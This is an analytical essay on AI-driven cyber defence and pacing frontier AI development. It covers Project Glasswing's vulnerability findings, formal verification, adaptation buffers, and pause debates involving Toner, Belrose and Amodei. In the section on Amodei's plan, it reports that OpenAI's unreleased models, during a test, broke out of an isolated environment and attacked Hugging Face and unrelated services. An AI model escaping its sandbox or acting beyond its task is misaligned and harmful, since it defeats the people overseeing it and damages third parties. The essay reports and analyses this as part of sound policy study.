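The largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave the model to selected defenders rather than releasing it to the public, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

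The roughly 50 partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the status of the serious flaws in those projects as of the update.

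| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had assessed them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers had confirmed them as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |
| Users had installed the patch | Unknown |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530, but most reports were recent, and the software industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it accepted that slow patching was part of the reason for the low figure. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

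The backlog had grown by the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which on November 2 listed 37,966 findings of all severities and only 217 fixes. Since September 8, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and is openly sceptical of Glasswing, but its records suggest the ledger undercounts fixes. It has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also appears to leave out fixes partners made to their own code.

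People cannot check and repair flaws as fast as AI models find them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had collected over 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic's new service sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that ask for them.

The quality of those findings is disputed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the service. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. But by VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed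 six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Curl is unusually well audited, so a scanner has fewer real flaws to find there.

Even accurate reports take time to read. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets around 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. In July the American government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting and patching of flaws.

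Companies that repair their own code move much faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview at this work. The figure covers flaws of every severity, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75 patches for serious flaws in open-source projects. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers who have to deal with reports from strangers.

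None of these counts measures how many attacks Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws. The patches may have arrived in time, or attackers may have had little use for the other flaws.

### What a more capable model adds

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and separated two skills that people often confuse, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

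Only one of those benchmarks was explicitly about defence, so the seven-month figure mostly reflects skill at attacking. Defenders can use that skill too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so nobody has to check it by hand.

Epoch found it much harder to say whether the model was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's main practical advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw was. Both would save reviewers' time, which the open-source projects lack most.

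Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later, more controlled test that Anthropic ran on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. The models received the old, unpatched source code and had to work out the rule themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Memory accounts for part of that improvement. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the scores were zero, one and five. Better models still seem to find more, though nine bugs is a very small sample.

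Information about the software also made a large difference. Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule the code was meant to obey. Developers often know such rules for their own software, while an attacker may have to guess them. Defenders could therefore do better than an attacker even with a slightly weaker model, at least on code they know well.

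### Who can use the best model

In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says for most of the partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations makes sense, because one fix by a major software supplier can protect all its customers. But the customers have to install the fix, and many also use software that no partner maintains.

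Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools, but Glasswing then had about 200 members. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

Defenders who have an account with a model may still be unable to use it in an emergency, so a laboratory's lead can be of little use to a hospital's security staff. During the attack on Hugging Face, a commercial model's guardrails hindered the defenders. In June, the Commerce Department's restrictions left Anthropic's customers without its two best models for over two weeks.

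### Toner's case for using the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments cannot keep a dangerous AI capability from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to prevent such access by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

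Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can find the few companies with enough chips to work at the frontier, but a fixed capability soon becomes cheap enough for many others to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

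Toner thinks that supporters of open models who conclude that governments should leave AI alone are ignoring the danger. Toner wants governments and companies to build defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier so that work can start sooner.

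A footnote in the essay discusses an argument close to premise 4. Some people told Toner that the frontier is what really matters, because defenders can use a newer model against anything less advanced. For example, they might use GPT-6 to stop attacks devised with GPT-5, or Claude 5's knowledge of biology to make vaccines against viruses designed with Claude 4. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one of many uses of the buffer. Others include training the staff of power and water companies and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack, neither of which requires a better model than the attacker's.

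The buffer may be too short for much of this preparation. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to eight months, and some of Toner's suggestions, such as a universal flu vaccine, would take far longer. Toner says the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, if infrastructure is too hard to overhaul, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Early forecasting is more valuable when the buffer is short, because preparations that take years have to begin before the capability exists.

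Toner also limits the argument to people who misuse AI. It does not cover attempts to slow or monitor frontier AI development, for which Toner finds chip controls more promising, so it has little bearing on a secret state programme trying to overtake the leading laboratories. It also leaves out the danger that AI systems might escape human control. People have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are, although they have long experience of adapting to criminals with new tools.

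### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach more systematically. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. Jamie Bernardi's shorter essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road safety as a comparison. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept rising and cars hadn't become slower. Seatbelts and later airbags made cars safer, and governments enforced speed limits and discouraged drink-driving.

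Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by the point at which it interrupts the harm. Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could keep its staff's contact details private, and the police could make punishment more likely.
- Defence stops the attempt from succeeding. Staff could learn to recognise such emails, and the company could let very few people see its most sensitive files.
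- Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the thief can't tell which to trust.

A better model could improve some of these measures, such as email filtering, but most would work without one. The same is true of the measures Bernardi and colleagues suggest for attacks on power or water systems, which include AI-enhanced defence, spare equipment, rapid repair plans and compensation. They offer these as illustrations and don't estimate how well each would work or what it would cost.

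Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the political case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restrictions on access can gain a few months at most, and that governments trying to gain more would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Such a system would also rely on a single barrier, which would fail everywhere at once if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models. A society that had not prepared in other ways would then suffer more.

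Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders have adopted superhuman tools before. Fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it crashes, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them for free, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for exploiting them. A fuzzer produces a crash, which someone still has to turn into an attack, and Epoch found that Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in writing exploits.

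Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could once take down major shopping sites. They consider Glasswing important but insufficient for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which remain poorly defended. The biggest weakness in their plan, which they acknowledge, may be that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government has not been good at providing these. Restricting a few companies is easier, which helps explain why officials keep returning to it.

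### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program cannot fail in certain ways. Unlike the defences described so far, in which people repair flaws after finding them, it also rules out failures that nobody has discovered yet. It used to take years of expert work, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude applied formal verification to 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

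Anthropic and its partner, the verification company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which can try millions of inputs but never all of them. Claude turned the tests into exact mathematical statements, for example that the program will finish without a crash or memory error on every input below a certain size. It then proved those statements for the compiled code, which is the form the processor runs, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and wrote the proof for the corrected version. Ordinary testing had missed one bug, in an image decoder, because triggering it took about 64 megabytes of input and over two gigabytes of memory.

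The guarantees cover only 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V processors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most phones and office computers use other kinds of processor. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report on the project, adds that the proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, and that Anthropic warns that verified software can still contain bugs. For example, a program that never crashes could still show private files to the wrong person.

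Someone also has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes correctly describing what the software should do and the conditions under which it runs. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point still holds. Verified code, like a patch, also has to be used. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists failure to adopt it as one of three barriers, along with missing tools and high costs.

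Proofs still matter for premise 4, because a sound proof holds no matter how capable the attacker's model is. If a program cannot make a certain memory error, a better model won't find a way to cause one. Defenders need capable AI to write such proofs with little effort, but they keep the benefit even if attackers later have better models. However, they have to prove the code again whenever they change it.

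### Where a capability lead helps little

Finding new flaws helps old systems least, because companies often keep running outdated versions of a library when upgrading might break something else. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat have found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java libraries through a programme called Lightwell. They rewrite each patch to fit the older versions their customers use, which removes one of the main reasons for delay in patching. But customers remain exposed until they apply the patch, and companies outside the programme have to wait for a public release. The two firms have not named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were, so outsiders can't judge how much the patches improve security.

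A better model might design a vaccine against an engineered disease faster, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread. Suppose that 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days. If nothing slowed the spread, it would pass 100 million after 100 days. If a better model meant the vaccine arrived on day 90 instead of day 100, about 26 million people would already have caught the disease. Those ten days would be an enormous benefit, but an attacker using a weaker model could still cause a catastrophe if that model were good enough to help make the virus.

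Defenders also struggle when an attacker needs only one success. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Better AI might raise the defence to 99.9%, cutting that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts would again have a 63% chance. AI makes attempts cheap, at little more than a dollar each with DeepSeek V4 Pro in AISI's tests.

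This calculation is too pessimistic for attacks with many stages, because the defender gets many chances to notice them. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, only about 3% of attacks finish unnoticed. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. Good monitoring might therefore stop even very capable models, though this remains largely untested.

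### Defence that needs no AI

A hospital can require a second proof of identity at login, keep detailed records of network activity and turn off features it doesn't use. Anthropic's May update recommends such measures because they help even when a patch comes late. The advice is old, but many organisations still haven't followed it.

Biological defence has similar options. An attacker who has learned from an AI model how to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. They can check every order, whichever model the customer used, even if nobody knew that model existed. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or try to make the DNA without a supplier. A skilled attacker with a good model might also disguise an order, so screening has to improve as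 AI does.

Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. A well-fitting mask filters an engineered virus just as effectively as a natural one with particles of the same size. Monitoring can reveal an outbreak before anyone knows its cause, and in the example above, noticing the disease ten days earlier would help as much as producing the vaccine ten days earlier. Toner stresses that these are sketches from someone who isn't an expert in biosecurity. These measures take years of preparation, and governments have to pay for them before the threat is visible.

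AI can improve all these defences, for example by recognising a disguised DNA sequence. But they don't depend on having a better model than the attacker, so a rule that slowed the leading laboratories would do little to weaken them.

### When premise 4 holds

Premise 4 is most plausible for flaws that defenders can repair quickly once found. A better model can find these flaws before the attacker's model does, and the people who run the software can install the fix in time. Even here, defenders may not need a better model when the attack comes. If they have already searched their code thoroughly with an equally good one, the attacker should find few serious flaws left. Curl seems to be an example, since weaker tools had already removed nearly every flaw that Mythos Preview might have found. But most software gets much less attention than curl, and new code keeps adding flaws.

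The premise also fits real-time contests, such as spotting an intruder who changes tactics every few minutes. A defender with a slower or less capable system could lose before a person could step in. There is little evidence on this, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

A smaller lead harms some organisations more than others. In the earlier example, a rule cut the defenders' head start from twelve months to six. With either head start, a browser company that needs two months to patch a flaw and update its users is safe, while a hospital that needs two years is exposed. The lost six months matter to organisations that need between six and twelve months. The Glasswing figures don't show how many organisations are in that group, because Anthropic's counts cover patching but not installation.

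Premise 4 is weakest for old equipment that nobody updates and for engineered diseases, where physical measures and preparation matter more than whose model is better. It does not hold for defences that work against any model, including stocks of masks and, within their limits, sound proofs.

A hidden project that got ahead of the leading laboratories would leave defenders with no adaptation buffer. They would have no better model to use against it and no earlier system to show them what was coming. Better AI would help them greatly, but they could not count on having it, so they would need to have already built the defences that work without a lead.

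## Whether slowing regulated laboratories lets hidden projects catch up

A government can enforce limits on AI training only at laboratories it knows about. Premise 3 is based on this idea, and Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* uses it to argue against a pause.

Supporters of a pause want every country that could build powerful AI to join, but Belrose thinks only some would, because a government could gain enormous economic and military benefits by staying out or cheating. Belrose expects governments outside the pause to invest more in AI while they had a chance to leap ahead. Progress there would continue somewhat more slowly, and would limit how long the pause could last.

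The essay also makes two objections that would apply even if nobody cheated. Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on current models, so a pause in 2023 would have left them studying systems no stronger than GPT-4. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, and Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years. If the pause then ended suddenly, developers could use all the extra power at once, and models might improve too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes.

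Belrose worries mainly about people losing control of AI and says little about defence against hidden projects. The argument still bears on defence because many people on both sides of the debate expect well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, as Amodei (2026) does in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If they are right, defenders lose some of their advantage whenever a hostile project catches up.

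### How fast a halt uses up a lead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower trails the frontier by six months and advances at half the frontier's former pace. Now the leading laboratories stop improving their models. If one unit of lead is a month of progress at the frontier's former pace, the follower gains half a unit every month, so after a halt of $h$ months

$$\text{lead} = 6 - \frac{h}{2}$$

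The formula works for any follower until it draws level. What happens next depends on whether the follower can make discoveries of its own.

| Months since the halt began | Lead if there had been no halt | Lead over a follower that does its own research | Lead over a follower that can only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 15 | Follower ahead by 3 | 0 |
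| 24 | 18 | Follower ahead by 6 | 0 |

A six-month halt cuts the lead to three months, and a twelve-month halt eliminates it. Once the lead is gone, a follower that can advance independently moves ahead. One that can only copy stays level until the leaders start again, because it has no better models to learn from.

If a follower moves at half the frontier's pace, a six-month halt cuts the leaders' lead from six months to three. Without the halt, the lead would have grown to nine months, so the halt leaves it six months shorter than it would have been. If the leaders then resume at their old pace, they need another six months to get back to a six-month lead.

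At the frontier's full former pace, the follower would catch up in six months. At a quarter of that pace it would take two years, and at a tenth, five years. Open-weight developers have stayed roughly four to eight months behind for some time, so they have been advancing about as fast as the frontier. But they had a regular supply of new frontier models to learn from, and nobody has measured how fast they would advance without it.

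### Innovators and imitators

People who warn that China would overtake a slower America often also say that Chinese laboratories advance by copying American models. *America First*, a newsletter post that appeared after Moonshot released Kimi K3, points out that these claims are in tension. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models, slowing American development might slow them too, so a slowdown may not need a treaty. The post calls this speculation and calls for measuring how much of each non-American release derives from the public abilities of American models.

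Followers probably depend on the leader for some of their progress, but not all of it. The same post credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American ones now use, so they would still make some progress without a leader. Suppose the follower in the example kept only a quarter of its usual speed once it had nothing left to copy. It would still draw level after twelve months, but after two years it would be only a month and a half ahead, compared with six months for a fully independent follower.

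Hardware would also hold it back. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little computing power, and that they stay close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in American export controls. An American halt would not give them any more chips. In November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America had ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. He concluded that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect was uncertain. But he was considering ordinary safety rules, and a year-long halt would reduce the lead far more. The lags that testers measured in 2026 were also shorter than Alexander's estimate.

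This evidence comes from open companies, but the same distinction should apply to hidden projects. A criminal group that adapts downloaded models can only copy others' work, so a state programme is the only kind of hidden project that could plausibly use a halt to get ahead.

However, a project that starts by copying others might later do original research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for several days. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. A hidden project that obtained models this good could use them to develop new methods, if it had the chips to run the experiments. The assumption that copiers can catch up but never overtake is therefore less safe now than it was in 2023.

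### Defensive work during a halt

In the example, an independent follower needs twelve months to reach today's frontier whether or not the leaders stop. A halt therefore doesn't reduce the time people have to prepare for abilities that the best models already have, provided their preparation can continue.

Defenders might need nine months to find and repair the flaws that today's best model could exploit. If they can keep working during a six-month halt, they finish in month nine, three months before the follower arrives. If the halt stops their work too, they start in month six and finish in month fifteen, three months too late. Rules could stop defensive work by accident, for instance by making defenders wait for permission to adapt a model. Belrose predicts a similar problem for safety research, because governments would want to inspect it in case it also made models more capable.

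A halt reduces the warning that defenders get of abilities no model has yet. If the frontier would normally reach an ability next month and the independent follower would reach it in month fourteen, defenders would have thirteen months' warning. A six-month halt would delay the leaders until month seven, leaving seven months' warning, and a twelve-month halt would leave only one. How much this matters depends on what defenders can do before they see the new ability. They can install patches and stockpile masks, but they can't search for flaws that only a better model would find.

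The Institute for Progress has proposed a way to keep defensive work going. The proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

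The institute would first have experts specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what point. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI abilities through the economy, making models safer, or making society more resilient to attacks. The institute also recommends public investment in defences against hacking and disease, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Even with these measures, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

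One of the institute's criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, the danger premise 3 describes. Moving resources meets that criterion better than stopping work, because a company that turns from risky research to finding software flaws is still building something that protects people.

The two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. A model that becomes better at finding flaws for defenders also becomes better at finding them for attackers. Belrose argues that research on making models safe is almost inseparable from research on making them capable, since the training that taught models to follow instructions also made them far more useful. A company could move its researchers to a "safety" team and change very little. In the institute's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they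 are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower AI development for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models. During a test, many copies worked together to break out of an isolated environment and attack outside services unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

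The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

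Amodei partly agrees with Belrose about the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to Belrose's point about feedback, though researchers would still have to wait to see problems that appear only in stronger models.

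On China, Amodei accepts the core of the argument that a pause backfires. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him and explains his condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wants to enlarge that lead by restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment, and by stopping smuggling, remote use of data centres and theft of weights. In the example, measures that cut an independent follower's pace from a half to a quarter of the frontier's would increase the time it needs to catch up from one year to two.

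A government following Amodei's condition would have to know how large its lead was. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and testers' estimates of how far visible Chinese companies lag differ by a factor of two. No estimate exists for a secret programme. A slowdown that was safe against DeepSeek and Moonshot could be too long if a hidden project were ahead of both companies, and governments might not find out until afterwards.

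### The six-week delay

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to make future frontier models more capable.

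Anthropic also took steps alone. It delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means making models do what people intend. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed the training by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider can check either the original date or the delay. The article considers some delay likely, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the products Anthropic was selling arrived on schedule.

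Even if the delay is exactly as Anthropic describes, it may have little effect. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the announcement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and adds that the model probably understates the effect slightly. The delay affects one stage of one company's work while its other research continues, so the company can make up much of the lost progress later.

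A complete halt of six weeks would let a follower moving at half the frontier's speed gain three weeks on it. If Lifland's estimate is right, the actual delay lets the follower gain little more than a day. Such a small delay would hardly help a hidden project catch up, but it would also give safety researchers very little extra time.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days by about two months. A follower moving at half the leader's speed would gain about a month if it were not bound by the longer waits. Defenders would also benefit, because the new model already exists during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts security and safety work, so its staff can use a model for defence before they use it to build a better one.

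Lifland thinks none of this is enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The plan risks part of America's lead for a chance at a deal. That is a reasonable bet if the pause is short, but it becomes a bad one if nobody knows when to give up on negotiating.

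### Whether a lead brings safety

President Trump rejected Amodei's first essay within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS", according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, America would lose the race to China. In Britain, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump. Amodei also thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He differs from Trump mainly in believing that America can safely give up some of its lead to work on safety.

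Other critics doubt that a lead protects anyone. Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it is supposed to be leading in. One country could have the best model while the other puts slightly worse ones into more factories and drones. A lead matters for defence when one side can mount an attack that the other cannot detect, counter or recover from, and a general ranking of models is weak evidence of that. Alexander thinks China's strategy is to accept a lag in models and try to win by applying them more widely.

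A bigger lead does not always make the leader safer, because it could provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent. Nobody knows how likely this is.

Chinese critics object to asking China to join a slowdown while also trying to hold it back. China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the state newspaper Global Times that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei contradicts himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips. Xiao Qian of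 Tsinghua University suspects that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese models.

These critics have their own interest in looser controls, and a commercial motive would not make Amodei wrong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used fear of China to resist regulation since at least 2018, but their motive would not make them wrong either. Still, Xiang is right that export controls, which buy time for a slowdown by democracies alone, may also make China less willing to join the agreement that a longer slowdown would need.

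A researcher at DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies Americans fear falling behind, also distrusts his American rivals and argues that a pause would backfire. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the researcher, Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. Liu writes that if he slowed down or sabotaged the work, other companies' models would still develop, and that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

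A lead may be of little value if the leading model is unsafe. The models that attacked Hugging Face came from one of the world's leading laboratories, and a hospital that gave such a system access to its network could be letting in an attacker. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to decide conflicts between countries. If a halt gives researchers time to make the leading model trustworthy, defenders could be better off even though a rival has gained several months.

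An unsafe model can still be useful for defence when people can check its work. When Claude wrote security proofs for open-source libraries, a separate program checked them, so users did not have to trust Claude. People can also test a patch before they install it. Defenders need much more trust in a model that watches a network and responds to intruders on its own, which is also where a lead in capability should help them most.

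### Which halts the objection damages

If one company stops alone, its rivals keep advancing. Hidden projects still trail the rivals' models, and defenders can still use those models, so the objection that a pause lets hidden projects catch up is weak in this case. The company mostly harms its own competitive position. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. A stronger objection to a halt by one company is that it achieves almost nothing.

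The objection is strongest if all the leading laboratories in democratic countries halt together while other countries carry on. The frontier then does stop, and the table applies. A halt of two or three months would shrink the lead but not eliminate it, especially if defensive work continued. A halt of a year or more could put a capable state programme in front, if it did its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier very far without American models to follow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he thinks America has ways of managing this danger.

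The objection mainly assumes that China's visible laboratories would keep working. A verified international halt would bind them too, so only cheats could catch up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that America and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. According to Kumari, Amodei also expects a broad agreement to be very hard to reach, because each side would gain so much by breaking it. He suggests starting with narrower agreements, such as bans on particular dangerous uses, where cheating would not give a country a decisive military advantage. In September the White House agreed to a much smaller step, setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

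Verification makes large secret sites risky, so a covert developer would probably have to work on a small scale. If it advanced at a tenth of the frontier's pace before the pause, a two-year pause would reduce defenders' six-month lead to about three and a half months. Defenders would still be ahead and would have had two years to repair the flaws that current models can find. Over a halt of several decades, such as the one MIRI has in mind, even this slow project would overtake them unless inspectors found it or restrictions on research kept it from making discoveries.

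Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it covered every relevant party. Someone who opposes a pause only because others would catch up should answer yes. Belrose would still answer no, fearing that a body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. Amodei also opposes a pause because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely.

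## Whether withholding open models delays attackers or defenders

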